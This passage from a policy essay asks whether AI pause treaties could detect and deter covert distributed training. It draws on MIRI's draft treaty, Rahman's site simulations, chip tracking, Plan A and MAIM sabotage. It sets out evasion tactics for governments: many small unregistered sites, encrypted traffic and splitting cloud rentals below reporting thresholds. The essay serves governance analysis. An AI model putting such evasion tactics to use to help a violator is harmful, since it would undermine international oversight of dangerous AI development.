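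*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run with a published account. The run trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 17 participants contributed at any one time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the lowest proposed limit. 0G Labs (2026), a company with a rival project, claimed in March 2026 that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. A run's size also depends on the amount of training text, so the parameter count alone doesn't show that this run was larger.

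Covenant's participants spent 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. That figure doesn't include the loss from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. The models were trained on different data with different recipes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of spreading out the work.

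Controlled comparisons exist only on a smaller scale, and they disagree. Epoch AI cites experiments in which splitting training across eight sites instead of one had the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent drop in model performance with eight separate groups of Google's chips and models of up to nine billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

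A covert run might need hundreds of sites. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplied the necessary compute by 1.5, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run on a single cluster. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, but it suggests that a violator with enough chips could supply the extra compute.

### An illicit run during a pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, has studied how a developer might evade it by spreading a training run over many small sites. The draft requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. A distributed run would therefore be illegal however small its sites were, though someone would first have to show that the sites were connected.

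In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates a well-funded developer that keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents. The sites have ordinary 100-megabit connections, and the developer has up to 740 days to finish the run. The table gives the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each of several run sizes.

| Training compute after distribution losses (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-cluster run that would produce an equally good model (FLOP) |
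|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Increasing a distributed run from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes 138 times as many sites, and the model is only about as good as one from a 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP run in a single cluster. One reason is that a small site has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on much more text than is ideal.

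The limit of 740 days comes from a formula for the longest run worth doing. If chips, algorithms and budgets keep improving, a long run will eventually lose to a shorter one that starts later with better resources. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the continuous growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Rahman assumes that under a treaty these would grow by 6%, 50% and 3% a year. The continuous rates are then 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.493 and give 2.03 years, or 740 days. At today's rates, the same formula gives about four and a half months. A violator worried about discovery might also stop sooner, but finishing in six months would take more than four times as many sites.

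### How MIRI expects to catch it

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes three ways others might discover such a network. When the agreement began, the parties would locate most existing AI chips, which would leave few to hide. Technicians would have to visit every site, and the treaty would protect and reward anyone who reported the network. The United States and China could inspect sites that they suspected or chose at random, and evidence at one site might lead to the others. MIRI concludes that a secret network would be highly unlikely to survive.

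That conclusion rests on a network of "tens of thousands of nodes". In Rahman's fuller analysis, published a month later, the runs covered need at most 4,706 sites, and two sites are enough to break the limit in MIRI's draft. Rahman is also less confident about catching governments, and rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but low against states. Challenge inspections get a medium rating against both.

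MIRI has also proposed changing the draft to require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would force a violator to use about five times as many sites for an equally good model and would add about 50% to the cost of a 10^25 run. It would not affect the two-site run, because those sites are already within the memory limit.

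The figures for larger runs are uncertain. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extends the results to up to 250 times that number. He assumes in the violator's favor that there is enough good text for the largest runs and that no site falls behind. In the other direction, he usually assumes that efficiency gets worse beyond the tested range, and Covenant's compression worked much better than the simulator originally assumed. The study is also a workshop paper, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference work. The estimates for two and 34 sites seem fairly safe because they stay close to what others have already done, but the estimate for 4,706 sites could be far off.

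### One discovery among many sites

The argument that a large network can't stay hidden relies on simple probability. If each of k sites independently has a chance q of discovery during the run, the chance that the other parties find at least one has the same form as in Shavit's sampling of chips:

1 − (1 − q)^k

The table applies this to an invented q of 0.1% and shows how high q would have to be for an even chance of finding at least one site.

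| Sites | Chance of finding at least one if q is 0.1% | q needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 29% |
| 34 | 3% | 2% |
| 625 | 46% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.07% |
| 4,706 | 99% | 0.015% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.007% |

Even a tiny chance of discovering each site makes discovery of the network almost certain if it has thousands of sites, but helps the other parties very little if it has two or 34. The argument therefore works for limits around 10^26 FLOP but not for limits of 10^24 or 10^25, unless inspectors are good at finding individual small sites.

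A site with sixteen H100s probably wouldn't stand out by its power use. It would draw roughly 16 to 24 kW, and even a 0.1 MW site would blend in with millions of ordinary businesses. Rahman also rates internet monitoring very low, because encryption hides the content of the traffic and its volume would be unremarkable. That leaves people, purchases and inspections as the main sources of q.

As with a single hidden site, making the sites smaller helps a violator only if q, each site's chance of discovery, falls faster than the number of sites grows. For example, the chance that at least one site is discovered would be 39% for 10,000 sites with a q of 0.005%, compared with 63% for 1,000 sites with a q of 0.1%.

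The assumption that sites are found independently is a bigger problem for the argument. One organisation would plan all the sites, so its precautions would tend to succeed or fail everywhere at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the precautions work perfectly, and that otherwise q, the chance of finding any one site, is 0.2%. The average q is still 0.1%, but the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sites falls from 63% to 43%. With 10,000 sites it is 50%, and adding more sites would not raise it further.

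The same dependence can hurt the violator. A shared supplier or an accountant who pays all the rents could expose the whole network, while a technician at a single site could not.

The chance that any technician will report the network depends on the country. If each technician could look after five sites, a network of 4,706 sites would need about 940 technicians. If each had a 0.5% chance of talking, as guessed earlier, the chance of at least one report would be 99%. If each had a one in 39,000 chance, the upper bound estimated from Iraq's nuclear programme, it would be 2%. Rahman's low rating for whistleblowers against states is consistent with the 2% figure.

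Random inspections don't depend on anyone revealing the training run. If 1,000 of a country's 100,000 small clusters belonged to the network, 230 random inspections would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only 34 belonged to it, inspectors would need about 6,800 inspections for the same chance. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The inspectors would also need a list of small clusters, but the draft exempts those clusters from registration.

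### What one discovered site reveals

Finding a site isn't the same as finding the network. A room with 16 H100s would be legal by itself, and its owner could deny any connection to the others. Let r be the chance that one discovered site gives inspectors enough evidence to prove the larger run. The detection probability is then

p = 1 − (1 − qr)^k

Suppose a training run is spread over 1,000 sites, each with a 0.1% chance (q) of being discovered, and each discovered site has a 10% chance (r) of exposing the rest. The chance that the whole run is exposed (p) is then about 9.5%, and the penalty must be about nine and a half times the gain to deter the violator. If every discovered site exposed the rest, p would be 63% and a penalty of about 0.6 times the gain would be enough.

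Closing one site wouldn't necessarily stop the run either. Douillard and colleagues designed their method to cope with hardware failures. When one group of chips drops out, the others keep training, and the missing group can catch up later. In a simulation with eight groups and 1.2 million chips, hardware failed more than once a minute, but the system still spent 88% of its time on useful work. A network built this way could probably also keep training if inspectors closed a few sites. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time instead of one by one.

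The sites have to exchange results, which may leave records. Covenant's participants used commercial cloud storage, and the Google system sends all its updates through a central coordinator. A covert network would need some equivalent, so r would depend partly on whether inspectors arrived before its operators could erase the records.

### The case for counting chips

Several of these problems disappear if investigators look for missing chips instead of hidden buildings. A gap of 75,000 chips in the records is the same size whether the chips are in one warehouse or 4,706 small rooms. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report on verification recommends mainly tracking chips, because many data centres don't train AI and only a few companies can make the chips. It also warns that monitoring large data centres encourages cheats to use many small ones.

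Distributed training makes chip accounting more effective in one respect, because it wastes computing power. Rahman's 10^26 run uses about 75,000 H100s for two years. A single hidden cluster running at 40% of full speed could do the same computation in that time with about 4,000. A violator that spreads out to avoid detection by satellite therefore has to obtain far more hardware without anybody noticing.

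Ruling out smaller runs would require almost perfect records. Epoch AI's data covers 20.2 million chips, and the 75,000 are about 0.4% of that total, so tracing 99.6% of it would be enough to rule out that run. The 34-site run needs only 544 chips and the two-site run only 32, so ruling out either would mean tracing more than 99.997%.

New chips could help by reporting their locations. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, an answer that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 km of the server. Rahman adds that it would also be a warning if many chips stopped answering at once. Another proposal would give chips temporary operating licences, so that a chip would stop working unless its owner renewed the licence.

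### What chip counts would miss

Most existing chips lack these features, and manufacturers often can't add them later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments may refuse to include chips in military data centres, and that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain untraced, which would be more than enough for every run in Rahman's table.

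Rented chips are another gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers divide up deposits. Every chip would be at its recorded location, and the companies would have to compare customer information to notice the divided run.

MIRI leaves most consumer hardware out of its tracking proposals because the hardware isn't yet powerful enough to matter, but it expects that this will have to change. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of decentralised AI, reports that the company Pluralis trained an eight-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of mixed chips, some of them in gaming computers. That model is small by current standards. A much bigger network, the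 volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, according to Epoch AI. But Folding@home recruited its volunteers publicly, which a covert project could hardly do.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports a broader objection from a sceptic named Mueller. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The objection is strong if a violator can use ordinary computers or a few dozen data-centre chips, but much weaker if the run needs 75,000 specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers.

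### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

Algorithmic progress can turn the second kind of run into the first. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Rahman assumes a factor of 1.5 under a treaty that restricts research. The table shows how long it would take before his smaller networks could achieve a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

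| Yearly reduction in compute needed | From 4,706 sites to 34 | From 4,706 sites to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Even if inspectors still had a 0.1% chance (q) of finding each site, their chance of finding at least one would drop from 99% to 3% and then to 0.2%. The number of missing chips would fall from about 75,000 to 544 and then to 32, so chip accounting would fail at the same time. The post *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a run size below which enforcement no longer works. With better algorithms, a violator can train more dangerous models below that size without getting any better at hiding.

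The parties could respond by lowering the compute limit and requiring registration of smaller clusters. Barnett points out that this makes monitoring harder and more intrusive, and that it stops working if someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. He therefore expects any pause longer than a few months to also need restrictions on research, including research into distributed training. Inspectors might track and interview the fairly small number of people who can advance the field. But a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres might also keep them away from its secret researchers, and interviews would help little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

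## Two proposed agreements: the gain from cheating and the penalty

Chip counts and inspections determine the detection probability, p. Whether a given p deters cheating also depends on G, the value of evasion, and L, the penalty. Two published proposals are detailed enough to allow rough estimates of G and L. One is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The other is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story.

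Both agreements begin with a deal between the United States and China. The draft treaty would halt the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. Plan A would slow it down, so that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at nearly everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

### What the agreements would limit

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Further training of an existing model, including models trained before the agreement, could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

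Developers have already trained models with more compute than the main limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and people could keep using existing models. A state that secretly trained a new model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore gain little, at least until algorithms improved. Secretly improving an old model looks more tempting, because the violator starts with a strong model. At 40% of full speed, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, which nobody would have to register, could pass the 10^23 FLOP limit in about six months.

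The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors have to prove that the run took place but not what it was for.

Plan A caps what AI systems can do instead of setting a fixed number of operations. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that both countries would raise the ceiling together and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Another essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan contains no decision procedures. That is a problem for deterrence as well as diplomacy, because somebody has to rule on whether a model has passed the ceiling, and a violator can dispute the ruling.

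| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of old ones | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Known chips | Monitored sites for all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Audited data centres called "whitesites" |
| Undeclared chips | Intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections | Sales records and the visibility of large data centres |
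| Chips likely to stay hidden | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | About 1.5% of the world total |
| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then disruption, up to destroying AI infrastructure | Destruction of chips installed under the deal |

The two agreements' inspection rights differ most at undeclared sites. The draft treaty would let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Under the agreement Astral Codex Ten describes, each country's auditors would enter the other's whitesites and chip factories, but the search for hidden chips would rely on customer records and on how hard it is to conceal a giant data centre.

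### How many chips would stay hidden

The draft treaty's range is a personal guess by a member of MIRI's team, who says nobody knows the true figure. The range includes chips a state hid before the agreement and ordinary graphics cards adapted for AI. He expects the number to fall as chips wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how quickly they do.

Plan A's 1.5% figure comes with a more formal estimate in its supplement on covert projects. Assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, the supplement estimates an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

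Both figures look optimistic for an agreement signed soon, given how many chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is above the top of MIRI's range. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, it is also more than 3% of the total, twice Plan A's share. A Chinese government that joined an agreement would have to declare the smuggled chips, but these are the ones it could omit without contradicting the manufacturers' sales records.

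Plan A's figure also assumes monitoring that nobody can yet do at this scale. Its supporters expect the technology to take one or two years to develop. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

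Even 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the low end of MIRI's range, could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of full speed, more than 100 times the draft treaty's limit. Tracking chips therefore could not prevent every covert run under either plan. Each plan relies on states choosing not to use the chips it misses, because the gain would be too small or the penalty too heavy.

### If a lead could be decisive

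Many people who worry about an AI race think the winner could take everything. If AI systems can do AI research, a small lead could widen by itself within months, and the leader might end up with weapons and an economy that no rival could resist.

A covert run is worth that much only if it works. Let V be the value of success and s the chance that the hidden chips are enough to achieve it, so that G = sV. Suppose a government thinks that success would be worth 1,000 times the harshest penalty it could face, and gives its covert project a 1% chance. Then G is ten times L, and the deterrence threshold is

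10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91

The four-step example in the first section deters a state only if G is below about 0.68 L. G would be that low only if the chance of success were less than about one in 1,500. On this view, no realistic inspection system would deter a government that thought it had a serious chance of winning.

The AI Futures Project argues that the chance of success would be tiny. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. In the Plan A story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. A hidden 1.5% would be three million, about 1/33 of the number doing legal research. With equally good methods, the covert project would need almost three years to do what the legal projects do in a month.

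If better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year, the hidden chips could match the legal projects' 2029 effort in a little over three years. If the yearly gain were 1.5 times, it would take between eight and nine years. This estimate is much cruder than the group's own model, but it suggests that "more than a decade" depends on slowing research as well as on finding chips. Plan A would slow research partly by making all AI research public, so that companies have less reason to pay for it. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, doubts that anyone could define "AI research" well enough to enforce such a rule. The covert project could also read whatever the others published, so under Plan A legal progress is meant to come mainly from adding chips.

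The advantage a state gains from a hidden cluster also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. In the discussion after the plan's release, the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one under a long shutdown, because legal projects would no longer be advancing. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, say that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total.

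One critic in the same discussion drew the opposite conclusion. Under Plan A, a secretly trained AI could help its owner seize some of the huge legal data centres and direct an economy already full of robots. If governments had dismantled the chip industry instead, the same AI would have little to take over, and its owner would have to build factories and drones where satellites could see them. The two arguments concern different parts of G. A moving frontier makes it harder for a covert project to get ahead, but increases what the project could do if it succeeded.

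### If governments fear the technology

A government that fears superintelligence has less to gain from building it first. Let r be the chance that success turns into a catastrophe that also destroys the violator, and X the cost of that catastrophe. The value of evasion becomes

G = s[(1 − r)V − rX]

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. If r is 0.1, G falls to zero when a government considers the catastrophe nine times as bad as winning would be good, and the government would then comply even without monitoring.

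Governments would probably sign a strict agreement only if they already felt some of this fear. MIRI says the political will for its treaty does not exist today but would appear if leaders came to share its concern. The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry therefore thinks neither the US nor China would attempt a covert project if the world had agreed to a plan like this.

Another participant replied that "the game theory doesn't work out this way", because a state that goes slightly past the limit keeps all of the advantage over its rival but shares the added danger with everyone else. If both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would set a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it.

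A small model shows how far this goes. Let x measure how far a state exceeds the limit. Suppose the advantage is worth 2x to the state and the added danger costs it cx², where a larger c means more fear. The state does best at x = 1/c, where its gain is also 1/c. If the penalty is 1, the deterrence threshold is 1/(1 + c):

| Fear (c) | Best excess over the limit | G | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
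| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Fear reduces the gain from cheating but doesn't eliminate it, so the agreement still needs inspections, though they can be much less reliable. This assumes that the other parties punish a small violation as heavily as a large one. If they respond to a tenth of the violation with a tenth of the penalty, the threshold in the last row goes back up to 0.50. Governments often prefer a mild response to a minor breach, and a patient violator could exceed the limit a little at a time.

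Slightly exceeding the limit is more tempting under Plan A, because that limit would be close to the level of the best legal AI systems. Under the draft treaty, a new model would give no advantage until it surpassed the old models that everyone still had.

The fear could also fade. A government that signs an agreement may be replaced by a less worried one, which would inherit the agreement and any chips its predecessor hid. Leaders also may not want what is best for their country. A participant in the discussion of Plan A objected that the plan treats "China" as a single actor and never explains why its leaders would accept a treaty that could weaken their hold on power. The reply was that their alternative is to lose the race to the United States, which would endanger them more. That gives them a reason to sign, but it also means a secret lead would be very valuable to them.

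MIRI's team has considered a way to measure G directly. International authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they thought a cheat might have, and see how far it got. The team has mixed feelings about this, because the shadow project might build what the treaty is meant to prevent.

### How long the project takes

Either estimate of G has to be set against the time a covert project needs. The earlier calculation for a year-long violation works for any length of project. If m is the monthly chance of discovery and T the number of months, then

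p = 1 − (1 − m)^T

Cheating does not pay if G is at most Lp/(1 − p), which works out as

G ≤ L[1/(1 − m)^T − 1]

The table uses two illustrative monthly rates.

| Length of project | p at 5% a month | Largest G deterred | p at 1% a month | Largest G deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 | 0.05 L | 0.01 | 0.01 L |
| 6 months | 0.26 | 0.36 L | 0.06 | 0.06 L |
| 24 months | 0.71 | 2.4 L | 0.21 | 0.27 L |
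| 10 years | over 0.99 | 470 L | 0.70 | 2.3 L |

With a 5% monthly chance of detection, the agreement can deter cheating for a gain almost seven times as large if a covert project takes 24 months instead of six. If a decisive advantage takes a decade, even a 1% monthly chance would deter a state whose gain was twice the penalty. The AI Futures Project's case against covert projects therefore depends more on their slowness than on any one method of detection. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, reports that the plan's authors overwhelmingly expect a covert Chinese project to fail if the parties carry out the verification competently.

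A violator that only has to exceed a fixed compute limit may need just a few days of computing. But it would have to hide the chips before the run, and the model and the people who trained it afterwards, so T should include the months of preparation and use. The figures in the table would then apply to the whole project, as long as discovery after the run still led to the full penalty.

As with a network of small sites, the agreement deters less if the violator's precautions might work perfectly. If there is a 50% chance that they do, and a 10% monthly risk of detection otherwise, the average risk starts at 5% a month. A 24-month project is then caught with probability 0.46, rather than the 0.71 that a constant 5% risk would give. The largest gain that the agreement can deter drops from 2.4 L to about 0.85 L.

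Deterrence also weakens once a project is under way. A government 18 months into a 24-month project faces only six more months of risk, so at 5% a month it will carry on if its gain is above 0.36 L. It may have even less reason to stop if the others would punish it for the first 18 months anyway. An amnesty for states that declare and close a covert project could help, but if states expected it, starting a project would be less risky.

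### What happens after detection

All these thresholds assume that somebody imposes the penalty. In a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a violator fears being caught only if it expects the response to leave it worse off than before. The wronged government might dispute what the evidence means, or its voters might refuse to pay for rearmament. In the 1930s, Britain was slow to respond even though it knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles.

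A response works like a fifth step in the first section's chain of events. If an effective one follows proof with probability c, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain, cheating does not pay when

pc ≥ G / (G + L)

A low chance of response weakens deterrence as much as a low chance of detection. If the chance of detection, p, is 0.40 and the chance of a response, c, is 0.50, then pc is 0.20, and the agreement deters a state only if its gain from cheating is less than a quarter of the penalty. If c is below the threshold for deterrence, the agreement fails to deter even when detection is certain.

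Both plans start with sanctions or diplomatic pressure, or assume that these are available. These penalties work best against small countries. The United States and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so either would have to punish the other directly and bear part of the cost. Sanctions can also be too slow, since a training run can finish in weeks and Iran's nuclear case took three and a half years to reach the council.

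A second response is to resume training to match the violator's effort, so that its lead lasts only until the others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months, which suggests that a rival with its chips intact could erase a modest covert lead fairly quickly. Their treaty leaves existing chips in place under monitoring. They acknowledge that a state could therefore break out openly at short notice, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take it a decade or more. However, the other states would also still have their chips, so they could match the breakout.

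But responding to a violation by doing the same ends the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone cannot convincingly threaten to build it.

Losing the agreement is also a penalty, and its size depends on how long the agreement would otherwise have lasted. If the agreement is worth one unit a year to a state and has ten years left, the state loses ten units by wrecking it, and a covert run worth five has a threshold of 0.33. With one year left, the threshold is 0.83, so members have more reason to cheat when everybody expects the agreement to collapse soon. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 Iran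 deal lasted barely two years before the American withdrawal.

### Sabotage and attack

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They argued that the leading powers are already in this position because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

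Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the violator, from deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act unlikely to succeed. MAIM works mostly by denial. If sabotage stopped nine in ten projects that rivals discovered, it would cut G sharply even if the violator suffered no other harm.

The threat is hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping a covert project, and the attacker considers losing the AI race as bad as a war. If the project has a 1% chance of succeeding, attacking makes sense only if the risk of starting a war is below 0.5%. If the project has a 50% chance of succeeding, the attacker could accept a risk of up to 25%. Rivals would therefore be most willing to attack when the project was close to success, but by then the violator might have copied its model to other sites. The attacker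 also needs to know where to strike. Satellites could locate a large data centre, but a training run spread over hundreds of rooms has no single target.

Escalation makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose the others attack a complying state by mistake with probability a, and that the attack hurts it as much as it would hurt a violator. Avenhaus's condition from the first section becomes

p ≥ (G + aL) / (G + L)

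As L grows, the right-hand side falls towards a but never below it. If an innocent state has a 20% chance of being attacked, even a very severe punishment can't deter cheating unless the chance of detection is above 20%. States that fear mistaken attacks would also have reason to harden their data centres, move them underground or strike first.

MIRI's team thinks that leaders who took extinction seriously would accept these risks and tell other countries to allow monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure, which the team calls "verification at gunpoint". The argument is consistent, because a government that sees a covert project as a threat to its survival has good reason to attack it. But if the other government shares that belief, cheating is already unattractive to it. The threat of attack would matter most as a deterrent when only one side is frightened, and the two sides would then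 also find it hardest to agree on how close a project was to disaster.

Plan A is meant to make destruction less dangerous by preparing for it. Each side would hold kill switches for chips that the other installed under the deal, or build its new data centres in third countries. American ones might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking the owner's territory. By the 2030s, much of the economy would run on those chips, so losing them would be a very large penalty.

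This arrangement would work better against an open breakout than against a covert run. The kill switches would not reach the hidden 1.5%, so a state close to success might accept losing the rest. The victim would also hesitate to use the switches, since the violator could destroy the victim's chips in return. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. A government reluctant to start a confrontation could always find some ambiguity in these, much as Iklé feared.

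### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

Negotiations between the United States and China have not gone as far as either proposal. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios and Reuters. Beijing's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

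A channel for reporting incidents is closer to the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds limits later. The channel creates no right to inspect and no penalty for a covert run. Meanwhile, either government could get better at detecting covert runs without needing the other's consent. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power abroad.
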